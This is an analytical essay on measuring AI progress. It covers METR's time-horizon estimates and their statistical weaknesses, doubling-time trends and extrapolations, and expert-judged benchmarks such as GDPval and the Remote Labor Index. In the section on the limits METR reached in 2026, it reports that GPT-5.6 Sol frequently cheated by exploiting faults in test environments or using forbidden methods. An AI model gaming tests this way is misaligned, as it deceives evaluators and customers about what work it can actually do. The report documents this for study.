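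Until March 2026, METR's calculation also contained a mistake that made all the curves slightly too flat and generally lowered the 80% horizons. The 27-minute figure for Opus 4.5 predates the correction, so it is probably too low.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a forum post that reanalyses the data, makes the opposite claim, that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because METR doesn't model the variation in difficulty. In a reply, a statistician who does some work with METR agreed with the post's approach to 80% horizons. But METR also tried a method that follows the success rate at each length without assuming a particular curve, and it gave Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, much the same as the standard method did. That result is hard to reconcile with a tenfold error, at least for the tasks in the suite.

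Human success also falls more slowly than Ord's model predicts. METR's testers succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, from which the model predicts a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. People may be better at recovering from their mistakes. Ord also suggests that the data mix strong and weak testers, which flattens the curve in the same way as mixing easy and hard tasks.

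At higher success rates, the estimated horizon depends heavily on the choice of curve. Ord's model would give Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while METR's curve would give it seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Kwa estimates that measuring them would require around 300 very varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99% at any length.

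### How good are the human times?

Nathan Witkin, a critic whom Nguyen and Fithian cite, objects that METR's testers are few and unrepresentative. They are few, with typically about four attempts per task, many of which fail. METR found that 80% of individual times fall within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four.

Even random errors in task lengths can inflate the best models' horizons, because the tasks listed as longest are likely to include some whose lengths were overestimated by chance. When METR tried to correct for this using its standard type of curve, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 25% to 40%, though METR can't rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

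By contrast, leaving out failed attempts tends to make the recorded times too short. If one tester finishes a task in three hours and two others give up after six, METR records a three-hour task. On many of the longest tasks, fewer than half of the testers succeeded. Testers also had a reason to stop early, because they could usually earn more by moving on to another task.

Kwa and colleagues applied their own method to the testers and got a human time horizon of about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Taken literally, that figure would make Opus 4.5's horizon three times as long as that of the testers whose times set the scale. Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low because many failures seemed to come from the payment scheme. That explanation is reasonable, but it means METR has no good measure of how reliably a skilled person does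 these tasks.

The testers were also new to the material, which could matter more than how many of them there were. METR tested this with five recent issues from one of its own code repositories. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The AI models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. The simplest job for the maintainers was adding comments to ten files, and none of about 30 AI runs succeeded at it.

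METR responds by narrowing its claim to say that its two-hour tasks are ones a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. The suite's tasks need little background knowledge, so the gap between contractors and maintainers should be smaller there than in METR's own repository. But for work inside an existing project, at the ratios METR found, work that would take contractors 100 years would take the maintainers 6 to 20 years.

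The same experiment gives a rare measurement of checking time. Maintainers needed an average of 3.5 minutes to judge each attempted fix. On a job that they could do in five minutes, checking at that rate would use up most of the saving, and one rejected attempt would cancel the gain from two accepted ones. (Easy fixes were quicker to check, so the real loss would be smaller.)

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

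Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis make a more basic objection, that human time is a poor measure of a task's difficulty. Ord gives the examples of some simple spatial puzzles, which people solve in moments but AI systems can't solve at all, and long routine calculations, which AI does almost instantly.

The objection is clearly right across fields. Kwa reports that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and he puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Even within software, OpenAI found no correlation between a freelance job's price and a model's success rate, though the price should roughly follow the hours required. Kwa says he still doesn't know why there was no correlation.

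A change that makes a task take people longer can also make it easier for an AI. In one experiment, METR took a task of finding a fact in a collection of files, replaced the file names with meaningless ones and made the question vaguer. The time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 also rose, from 34% to 50%. The original wording had led o1 to search for a name that didn't quite match the file, while the vaguer wording made it search more widely.

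Over METR's whole suite, though, human time is a fairly good predictor of how hard a task is for AI. In the original data, it accounted for about 80% of the variation in average success rates. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed the overall relationship with a more flexible model, which estimates each task's difficulty for AI from the results and compares it with human time. Between two and 30 minutes, however, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

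METR's recordings of its testers suggest a possible cause. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, many testers spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Much of the measured time may therefore have had little to do with the task's difficulty.

Witkin also objects that METR's tasks are too tidy and that automatic scoring leaves out much of what makes real work hard. Kwa and colleagues had anticipated this and rated the longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as hidden scoring criteria, limited resources and mistakes that can't be undone. The average score was 3.2 and none exceeded 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. For tasks of the same length, each extra point lowered the average success rate by about eight percentage points.

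The paper reports that AI improved just as quickly on the messier tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the tidier and the messier half. This supports using the suite to track progress, but not using the horizon to measure how much ordinary work AI can do. The suite has no tasks as messy as writing a research paper, and METR later found that AI performs substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. Companies also train their models on tasks that software can score, so Kwa expects it to be hard to build a test from such tasks that doesn't overstate real-world performance at least a little.

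### The limits METR reached in 2026

METR made about as few tasks as it could when it designed the suite. Good tasks are expensive, and the team only needed acceptable error bars, as one of the paper's authors explained in a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. The tasks were enough to compare models whose horizons ranged from seconds to an hour. But *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, the range that mattered for the best models in 2025. Since the topics of those tasks were public, a company could, even by accident, improve its result by training on similar tasks.

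The larger suite changed some results considerably, even though it kept 155 of the original 170 tasks in some form. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Opus 4.5 changed less, from 289 to 320 minutes. In its progress report for February 2026, METR already called the new suite "nearly saturated", meaning the best models passed almost everything in it.

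None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours, and only five of the 228 take 16 hours or more. Since May 2026 METR has warned that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. With so little data at the top, a model's result depends heavily on how METR analyses it. METR's note on modelling choices allows this comparison for Opus 4.6:

| Change to the calculation | 50% horizon |
| --- | --- |
| None | 11 h 59 min |
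| Treat all tasks under 15 minutes as passed | 9 h |
| Correct for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Leave out tasks that are public | 7 h 11 min |
| Leave out public tasks and correct for errors | 5 h 20 min |

A handful of public RE-Bench tasks had an especially large effect, adding almost five hours to the horizon. Opus 4.6 passed three of them on every run, while Opus 4.5 had passed them on 0%, 25% and 50% of runs. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the new model is simply good at this type of problem.

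Cheating caused an even larger spread in estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model exploits faults in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested on its standard scaffold. It normally counts such runs as failures, which gave Sol a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, which is nearly seven weeks of full-time work (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

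METR also tried discarding the cheating runs, but this left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The estimate was then 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five work-years).

When counting work, it makes the most sense to treat cheating as failure, because a customer who asked for a working program can't use a trick that only passes the test. But the resulting estimate of 11.3 hours may understate what Sol could have done without cheating. METR believes the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might have turned some of those failures into real solutions.

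METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to judge that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks.

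## Whether time horizons grow exponentially

On a logarithmic chart, each doubling takes up the same height, so exponential growth makes a straight line. METR's time horizons have stayed fairly close to a straight line since 2019, but the line became steeper around 2024. For the newest models, the margins of error are too wide to rule out a bend in either direction.

### The series since GPT-4

The table gives 50% horizons for models that were the best METR had measured when they came out. Most values come from METR's January 2026 release. The figure for o1 comes from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

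| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
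| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | 16 hours or more | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week | – |

The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 12 times the lower end. The lower end is below the estimate of roughly six hours for GPT-5.2, the previous leader, which came out two months earlier. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the Opus 4.6 estimate, then 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours. The estimate for Mythos is even less certain, because METR added that model to its chart on the same day as its warning about horizons above 16 hours.

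The last row comes from METR's newest results, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks with much longer estimated human times than those in the old suite.

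Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the two figures people now quote most, both taken from The Information. GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week (presumably at the usual 50% success rate), and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures are second-hand and rounded. If "about a work week" meant 30 hours instead of 40, Astra would be about six weeks further back on the trend.

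Models did worse on tasks that need judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had tested Opus 5.5 on a similar task in September, using a set of rated conceptual arguments.

The press accounts differ on how far short the models fell. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on test design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago, while Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. Grades like these can show improvement, but they can't be used to calculate a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-check tasks will remain difficult to establish.

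### What changes the doubling time

In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR published these doubling times, with 95% intervals for some of them:

| Models included | Original tasks | Larger suite | Growth per year, larger suite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
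| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The 3.6 months in the November reports is about 110 days, or tenfold growth a year.

The choice of starting year has the largest effect on the estimated doubling time. On the larger suite, the doubling time in the bottom row is less than half that in the top row, although both rows include the same recent models. A later start shows the current pace better but leaves fewer models to fit, so a single odd result can change the estimate.

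The mix of tasks also affects the measured doubling time. The larger suite lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised GPT-5's, which made the line steeper and shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The two figures for the period since 2019 agree closely partly because METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so both lines start from the same three points.

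The software that runs the tests can also change a model's measured time horizon. On the original tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of 9.2 minutes with METR's old software and 6.0 minutes with the new. Most of the differences METR found were smaller, but GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its lower value makes any trend line that starts in that year steeper.

METR's trend lines include only the best models at each date, which were 11 of the 14 models on the larger suite. Akimov (2026), in *AGI Progress Journal*, recorded a horizon of 6.5 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out on the same day as Opus 4.6. That was slightly below GPT-5.2's 6.6 hours at the time, so GPT-5.3-Codex does not belong on such a line. Including only record-setting models is the right choice for describing the frontier, but a model is more likely to count as a record if METR overestimates its horizon, and may drop out if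 METR underestimates it. Since the errors have grown with the horizons, this selection probably makes the recent part of the line look steeper than it is.

METR's correction of March 2026 had a smaller effect. It reduced the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 to 12 hours, about a quarter of a doubling, or about a month of progress at the recent pace. If GPT-4's value stayed the same, the average doubling time between the two models rises from 133 to 138 days. The correction matters more for arguments that rely on the last point in the trend, such as Akimov's in February, which used the 14.5-hour estimate to argue that the growth rate itself was accelerating. The doubling times in the table also predate the correction.

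### Straight line or curve

METR used models released between early 2019 and March 2025 to compare exponential growth with linear growth, which adds the same number of minutes each year, and hyperbolic growth, which keeps speeding up until the time horizon reaches infinity at a fixed date. The exponential curve fit much better than either alternative. But most of the models in the table above were released after March 2025, so this comparison can't show whether growth has sped up since then.

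In the table, the horizon doubled roughly 3.5 times in the 21 months between the releases of GPT-4 and o1, and roughly 5.9 times in the 21 months between o1 and Astra. The average doubling time fell from 180 days to 108, which is too large a change to be due to rounding. Within the second period, it was 118 days from o1 to Opus 4.5 and 97 days from Opus 4.5 to Astra. That difference is small given how uncertain the measurements are, particularly as Astra's figure comes from a changed set of tasks.

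Two straight lines that meet around 2024 fit these numbers at least as well as a steadily steepening curve does. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds a clear acceleration on several measures, around when the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Companies train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and therefore works best on tasks that a program can check. Epoch AI warns that progress on harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up in the same way.

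If reinforcement learning caused the change, the faster pace could be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once this training makes up a sizable share of spending on computing. A company can raise that share quickly while it is small, but after that it can increase the training only as fast as its total budget grows. If the reported doubling time of 3.6 months is right, the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, because that pace equals the tenfold yearly growth the post described at the start of the year.

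The January doubling times can also be tested as forecasts. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025. By Astra's release in September 2026, a doubling time of 196 days would have given 14.5 hours, 131 days would have given 24 hours, and 89 days would have given 49 hours. Astra's reported 40 hours is closest to the fastest forecast. But the interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 2.8 to 12 hours, so growth to 40 hours could imply a doubling time anywhere from 74 to 165 days.

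Future data will separate the curves only slowly. Suppose the horizon is 40 hours now and the next doubling takes about 3.6 months. After that, the doubling time could stay the same, or each doubling could take 10% less or 10% more time than the one before:

| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each 10% longer | 320 hours | 1,600 hours |
| Constant | 400 hours | 4,100 hours |
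| Each 10% shorter | 580 hours | 55,000 hours |

After one year, the highest forecast is less than twice the lowest, and an interval as wide as Opus 4.6's would contain all three. After two years, the highest is more than 30 times the lowest. To tell the forecasts apart sooner, METR would need intervals narrower than about 25% either side for time horizons of several hundred hours. It would have to find many new tasks of that length and people to do them.

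A curve that levels off is harder still to rule out. METR rejects a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling, because it has seen no sign of slowing. It adds that when only the early part of such a curve is available, tiny changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. For example, if horizons were heading for a ceiling of 2,000 hours (one work-year), growth at 40 hours would be only 2% slower than at the beginning, and the doubling time would have risen from 3.6 months to less than 3.7. The lack of a visible slowdown is therefore very weak evidence against a ceiling 50 times higher than today's horizon.

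*How to game the METR plot* argues that the exponential growth in time horizons is almost a product of METR's method. METR's curve relates success to the logarithm of the time tasks take humans, so solving one more task tends to multiply the horizon by some factor. Suppose a suite has 20 tasks of one to two hours, 20 of two to four hours, and so on. A model that passes 20 more tasks than its predecessor then has roughly double the horizon. If each new generation passes about 20 more, the horizon grows exponentially while the test score rises linearly.

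This argument is right about the conversion, but the method doesn't ensure that scores keep rising at a steady rate. If scores had stalled, the horizons would have stalled too. The argument does show that the exponential trend depends on measuring difficulty in hours.

### Other fields and another scale

The pattern extends beyond METR's own tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and competitive programming were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer by sight were far shorter but growing at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. Growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any field METR examined. But differences in doubling time compound, so over three years a horizon that doubles every four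 months grows 512-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows about 3.5-fold.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Both trends are linear, adding about the same number of points each year.

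They nonetheless agree with the exponential trend in horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam describes a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points a year, it doubles every 3.7 months, almost exactly the rate in the November reports. The same progress can therefore appear as a straight line on a chart of ECI points and as an exponential curve on a chart of hours.

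The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, compares the logarithm of the horizon to a chess rating. A model has even odds of completing a task with the same "rating", just as two equally rated players have even odds against each other. The ratings of chess programs have also risen roughly linearly over the decades, with a long plateau from about 1997 to 2007. People don't usually describe this as exponential growth in chess ability, but it would look exponential if we converted the ratings into a quantity that doubled every hundred points.

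Hours are still the more useful scale here, because a century of work is a number of hours, while an ECI point has no meaning outside the index. The index is better for comparing rates of progress, since it draws on many tests and doesn't require knowing how long each task takes a human. It provides little evidence that frontier progress has kept accelerating since 2024. Progress at a single company can differ from this overall trend. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's own index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before.

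### From a week to a century

If the horizon is 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, the time needed to reach any other length is:

months = 3.6 × log₂(target hours ÷ 40)

A work-year of 2,000 hours is 50 times as long as a 40-hour week, so going from a week to a work-year takes 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months. A century of work is 5,000 times as long as the week, which takes 12.3 doublings, or about 44 months. If the count starts at Astra's release in September 2026, models would reach the work-year in May 2028 and the century in May 2030.

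These dates depend heavily on the growth rate. At the old doubling time of seven months, the time horizon would reach a work-century in late 2033. If each doubling took 10% longer than the last, reaching a work-century would take 80 months instead of 44, and if each took 10% less time, it would take 26 months. The time to reach a work-year varies less, at 26 months in the first case and 16 in the second.

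Requiring a higher success rate delays the dates by less than one might expect. Naam reports an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Mythos in early 2026. At the same growth rate, that horizon would reach a work-year around the end of 2028 and a century of work two years later. This assumes that the 80% horizon keeps doubling as quickly as the 50% horizon, as METR has found it has so far. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that there is no such record for 95% or 99% success, where the trend might differ.

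The best reason to take the extrapolation seriously is how long the trend has lasted. GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds, according to Lee, so reaching a 40-hour week took 16 doublings. Reaching the century requires another 12. People who extended the trend cautiously have also tended to guess too low. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year and gave only a one-in-five chance of more than 40. In April, Lee expected week-long tasks some time in 2027. If the reports about Astra are correct, models could do week-long tasks by September 2026.

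But the growth has depended on inputs that were themselves growing exponentially. Barak cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the computing power used for training doubles every six months, and notes that each further doubling is harder to pay for. Models may also eventually need results from physical experiments, which they can't speed up in the same way. He saw no slowdown from either cause when he wrote, and adds that AI could speed up the growth by doing some of the research that improves it.

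It is less clear whether the trend holds outside the test suite. Barak is sure that models perform a good deal worse on messy real work, but he suspects that this divides the horizon by a roughly constant factor. In that case, real-world horizons would be shorter than METR's but would double just as fast. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and the testers unrepresentative. If these biases are the same for every model, they likewise change the level of the line but not its slope.

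Naam argues that the loss is growing. Using data on the companies' own work, he estimates that the 80% time horizon for real research tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on the ECI are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

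OpenAI's published success rates give some support to both views. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting the type of curve METR uses to each month's two rates, with each group of tasks placed at the geometric mean of its range, gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. That is a doubling every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon, however, rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes, a doubling time of more than a year and a half.

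This is a rough calculation from four numbers, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the tasks those numbers cover. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. If they moved on to harder tasks, the success rates understate how fast the models improved. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that reliability on real work is improving as quickly as the 50% trend.

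Measuring how long a human takes becomes impractical at these lengths, and eventually impossible. Lee notes that METR pays its testers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to do it. An attempt at a work-year task would cost at least $100,000. No one person could finish a task that takes a century, so any figure for its length would have to be the sum of the estimated times for its parts.

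Barak objects that because people need sleep and share work with others, they divide long projects into parts that take a day, a week or a quarter, each with a goal and some way of telling whether it succeeded. He believes that even Andrew Wiles, who spent seven years proving Fermat's Last Theorem, broke the problem into intermediate results. There may be very few real tasks that take a year or more and can't be split. Barak thinks the measure might stop making sense beyond a certain horizon, or that an AI that reached that horizon might be able to do the work of any number of people for any length of time.

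The second possibility would make the 2030 date too late. If models could reliably do week-long pieces of work, divide a project into such pieces, pass on the necessary context and notice when the pieces didn't fit together, they could do a century-long project without having a century-long horizon. But a 200,000-hour project contains 5,000 pieces of 40 hours each, and at a 50% success rate about 2,500 of the first attempts would fail. A person or program would have to find these failures before later work relied on them.

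## Professional work judged by experts and clients

Software can mark most of METR's tasks, but there is no automatic test for a sales quote or an advertisement. A person has to decide whether the result is good enough to count towards gross output. Several research groups have hired people to make this judgement. In 2026, these judges accepted about 16% of the best model's work on one test and 74% on another, partly because the groups asked them different questions.

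### Choosing between two files

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The test covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product, and within each sector the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, often some reference files, and the expert's finished result. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives examples such as a price quote for medical equipment and a report on an insurance claim.

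The human hours are the experts' own estimates, which other experts checked. Patwardhan and colleagues give two averages for the 220 public tasks. Their analysis of speed and cost uses 404 minutes and $361 per task, while their summary statistics show 9.5 hours and $398. Using the higher average raises any total in human hours by about 40%. The dollar figures are hours multiplied by the median wage for the occupation, not prices that clients paid.

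For each task, an expert in the same occupation ranks two or more unlabelled results, one of which is the human's. Each comparison takes over an hour, and two experts agree 71% of the time. When the benchmark launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score, 74% (60% wins and 14% ties).

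Part of the score reflects how a file looks. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy. A general prompt telling GPT-5 to check its formatting and correctness raised its win rate by five percentage points. Presentation matters in professional work, but it is also the easiest part for a model to fix.

GDPval's experts needed an average of 109 minutes to assess a result, which reduces what a win saves. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate how long a task takes if an expert tries the model once and redoes everything when the result isn't good enough:

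expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human time

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, 90 times faster than the experts, and had a win rate of 39%. If an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing each result and 404 minutes redoing the task when the result doesn't win, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. This is only 1.12 times faster than working alone. GPT-4o won so rarely that using it made the expert slower. With the same review and running times, GPT-5.2 Pro's win rate of 74% would give a speedup of 1.85.

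GPT-5's gross output was equivalent to 158 minutes of human work per task, but its net output was 49 minutes. At GPT-5.2 Pro's rate, producing 100 net work-years would take about 63,000 such tasks, and reviewing the results would take 57 people a year.

### Accepting a whole commission

The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) uses jobs that freelancers had already done. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought work samples from freelancers on Upwork, added a few from elsewhere, and kept 240 projects. These took people an average of 28.9 hours and cost an average of $632.60, or about $22 an hour, compared with $54 in GDPval. The medians were 11.5 hours and $200. One project, a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations, took 60 hours.

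Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and with the client's brief. They judge whether it is at least as good as the freelancer's, so that a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that a majority of evaluators pass. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but two people who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time.

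At launch, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. Their combined price was $1,720, or 1.2% of the value of all the projects, so counting projects overstated its share of the work. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of AI results, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. For example, a client who had asked for an eight-minute video got one that lasted eight seconds.

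By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or about 38 projects, on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard, followed by Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. The best score at launch was 2.5%, so it has doubled roughly every three months. It can't double three more times, because that would take it past 100%.

Better testing conditions explain some of the rise. Brand and Burnham report that the first evaluations gave models only one hour per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a setup with up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticises the work until it accepts it or the budget runs out. But Opus 4.5 already had a longer time limit and more software, and it reached only about 4%, so much of the later improvement probably came from the models.

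The 240 projects total about 6,900 human hours, or three and a half work-years. If the projects that Fable 5 completed were of average length, it did about 1,100 hours of acceptable work, slightly more than half a work-year.

### Why the scores are so far apart

GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval but an automation rate of 1.7% on the RLI, partly because the judging rules differ. An expert who compares two files has to rank them even if neither is ready to use, so a flawed result can beat a weak human one. A client who commissioned a whole project can reject it because one part is missing. If a project has ten parts and a model gets each right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole project only 11% of the time.

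Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, while the RLI leans towards video, 3D models and design because evaluators must be able to judge the results by looking or listening. Brand and Burnham point out that models are generally weaker at this kind of work, and that programs such as Photoshop don't run on the Linux computers the agents used. The agents' successes on the RLI were often in writing, audio editing or making logos.

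The greater length of RLI projects probably explains little of the gap. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as human time increased. The models could not do some work that takes a professional little time, such as transcribing music, but they could finish in minutes some digital art or coding jobs that take a professional hours.

Neither test includes the conversations in which a client works out what they want. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, and GPT-5 did worse. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would not mean AI could do these jobs from start to finish. People would spend less of their time carrying out tasks and more planning, delegating and checking.

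### Fast horizons and slow success rates

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested far more tasks, but much smaller ones. They used GPT-4 to select tasks from the US Department of Labor's list for each occupation, keeping those where a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and containing all the necessary information. Forty-one models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered them in up to 700 words.

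People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers without being told that AI had written them. They also estimated how long each task would take a person, and the median was 2.75 hours. The final data contain 60,845 ratings of answers to 12,078 examples, which cover 6,648 tasks.

The scale runs from 1 to 9, and a score of 7 means a manager would accept the answer without edits as minimally sufficient. About 60% of answers reached this level. Half were at least as good as an average worker's (a score of 8), and 27% were better than that.

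The title refers to two ways AI could improve. In a crashing wave, models quickly go from failing at tasks of a certain length to succeeding at nearly all of them. In a rising tide, success rates improve gradually for short and long tasks alike. Mertens and colleagues found a rising tide. Success rates were only about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks that took ten times as long, and the curve of success rate against task length was a quarter as steep as the one they calculated from METR's data.

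For the best models at each date, success on tasks of about 1.5 hours rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. At that pace, the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. Yet the time horizon at a fixed success rate doubles every 2.7 months. METR's logistic curve, with an ability term a that rises over time t, shows how both figures can come from the same data:

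logit(p) = a(t) − b·ln(h)

Here p is again the chance of success and h the human time. Solving for h gives the horizon at a success rate q:

ln(h) = (a(t) − logit(q)) / b

Only a(t) changes over time. If it rises by a′ a year, ln(h) rises by a′/b a year, and the horizon h doubles every (ln 2) × b/a′ years. A flatter curve has a smaller b, so the horizon grows faster even if the models improve no faster.

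At a fixed task length, by contrast, the success rate p rises by a′·p·(1 − p) a year, so the failure rate falls by a fraction a′·p of itself each year. The failure rate therefore halves in roughly (ln 2)/(a′·p) years, and b doesn't appear in this formula.

Mertens and colleagues estimate that a′ is 0.411 and that a tenfold increase in task length lowers the log-odds by 0.308. Dividing 0.308 by ln 10 gives b = 0.134. The task length then doubles every 0.693 × 0.134/0.411 = 0.226 years, or 2.7 months. At a 70% success rate, the failure rate halves in 0.693/(0.411 × 0.7) = 2.4 years.

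Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of 90-minute tasks and then improves by 0.411 in log-odds over a year. The table shows what happens with three different slopes:

| Fall in log-odds for tenfold length | Success on 90-minute tasks after a year | Task length at 60% success after a year | Doubling time of task length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.08 (METR's tasks) | 69% | 3.6 hours | 9.5 months |
| 0.308 (workers' ratings) | 69% | 32 hours | 2.7 months |
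| 0.0308 (ten times flatter) | 69% | over 10 billion work-years | 8 days |

In every row, a user would see the same improvement on 90-minute tasks: nine more successes in every hundred attempts. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates. When the curve is almost flat, a slight upward shift adds very little automation but gives an extremely short doubling time.

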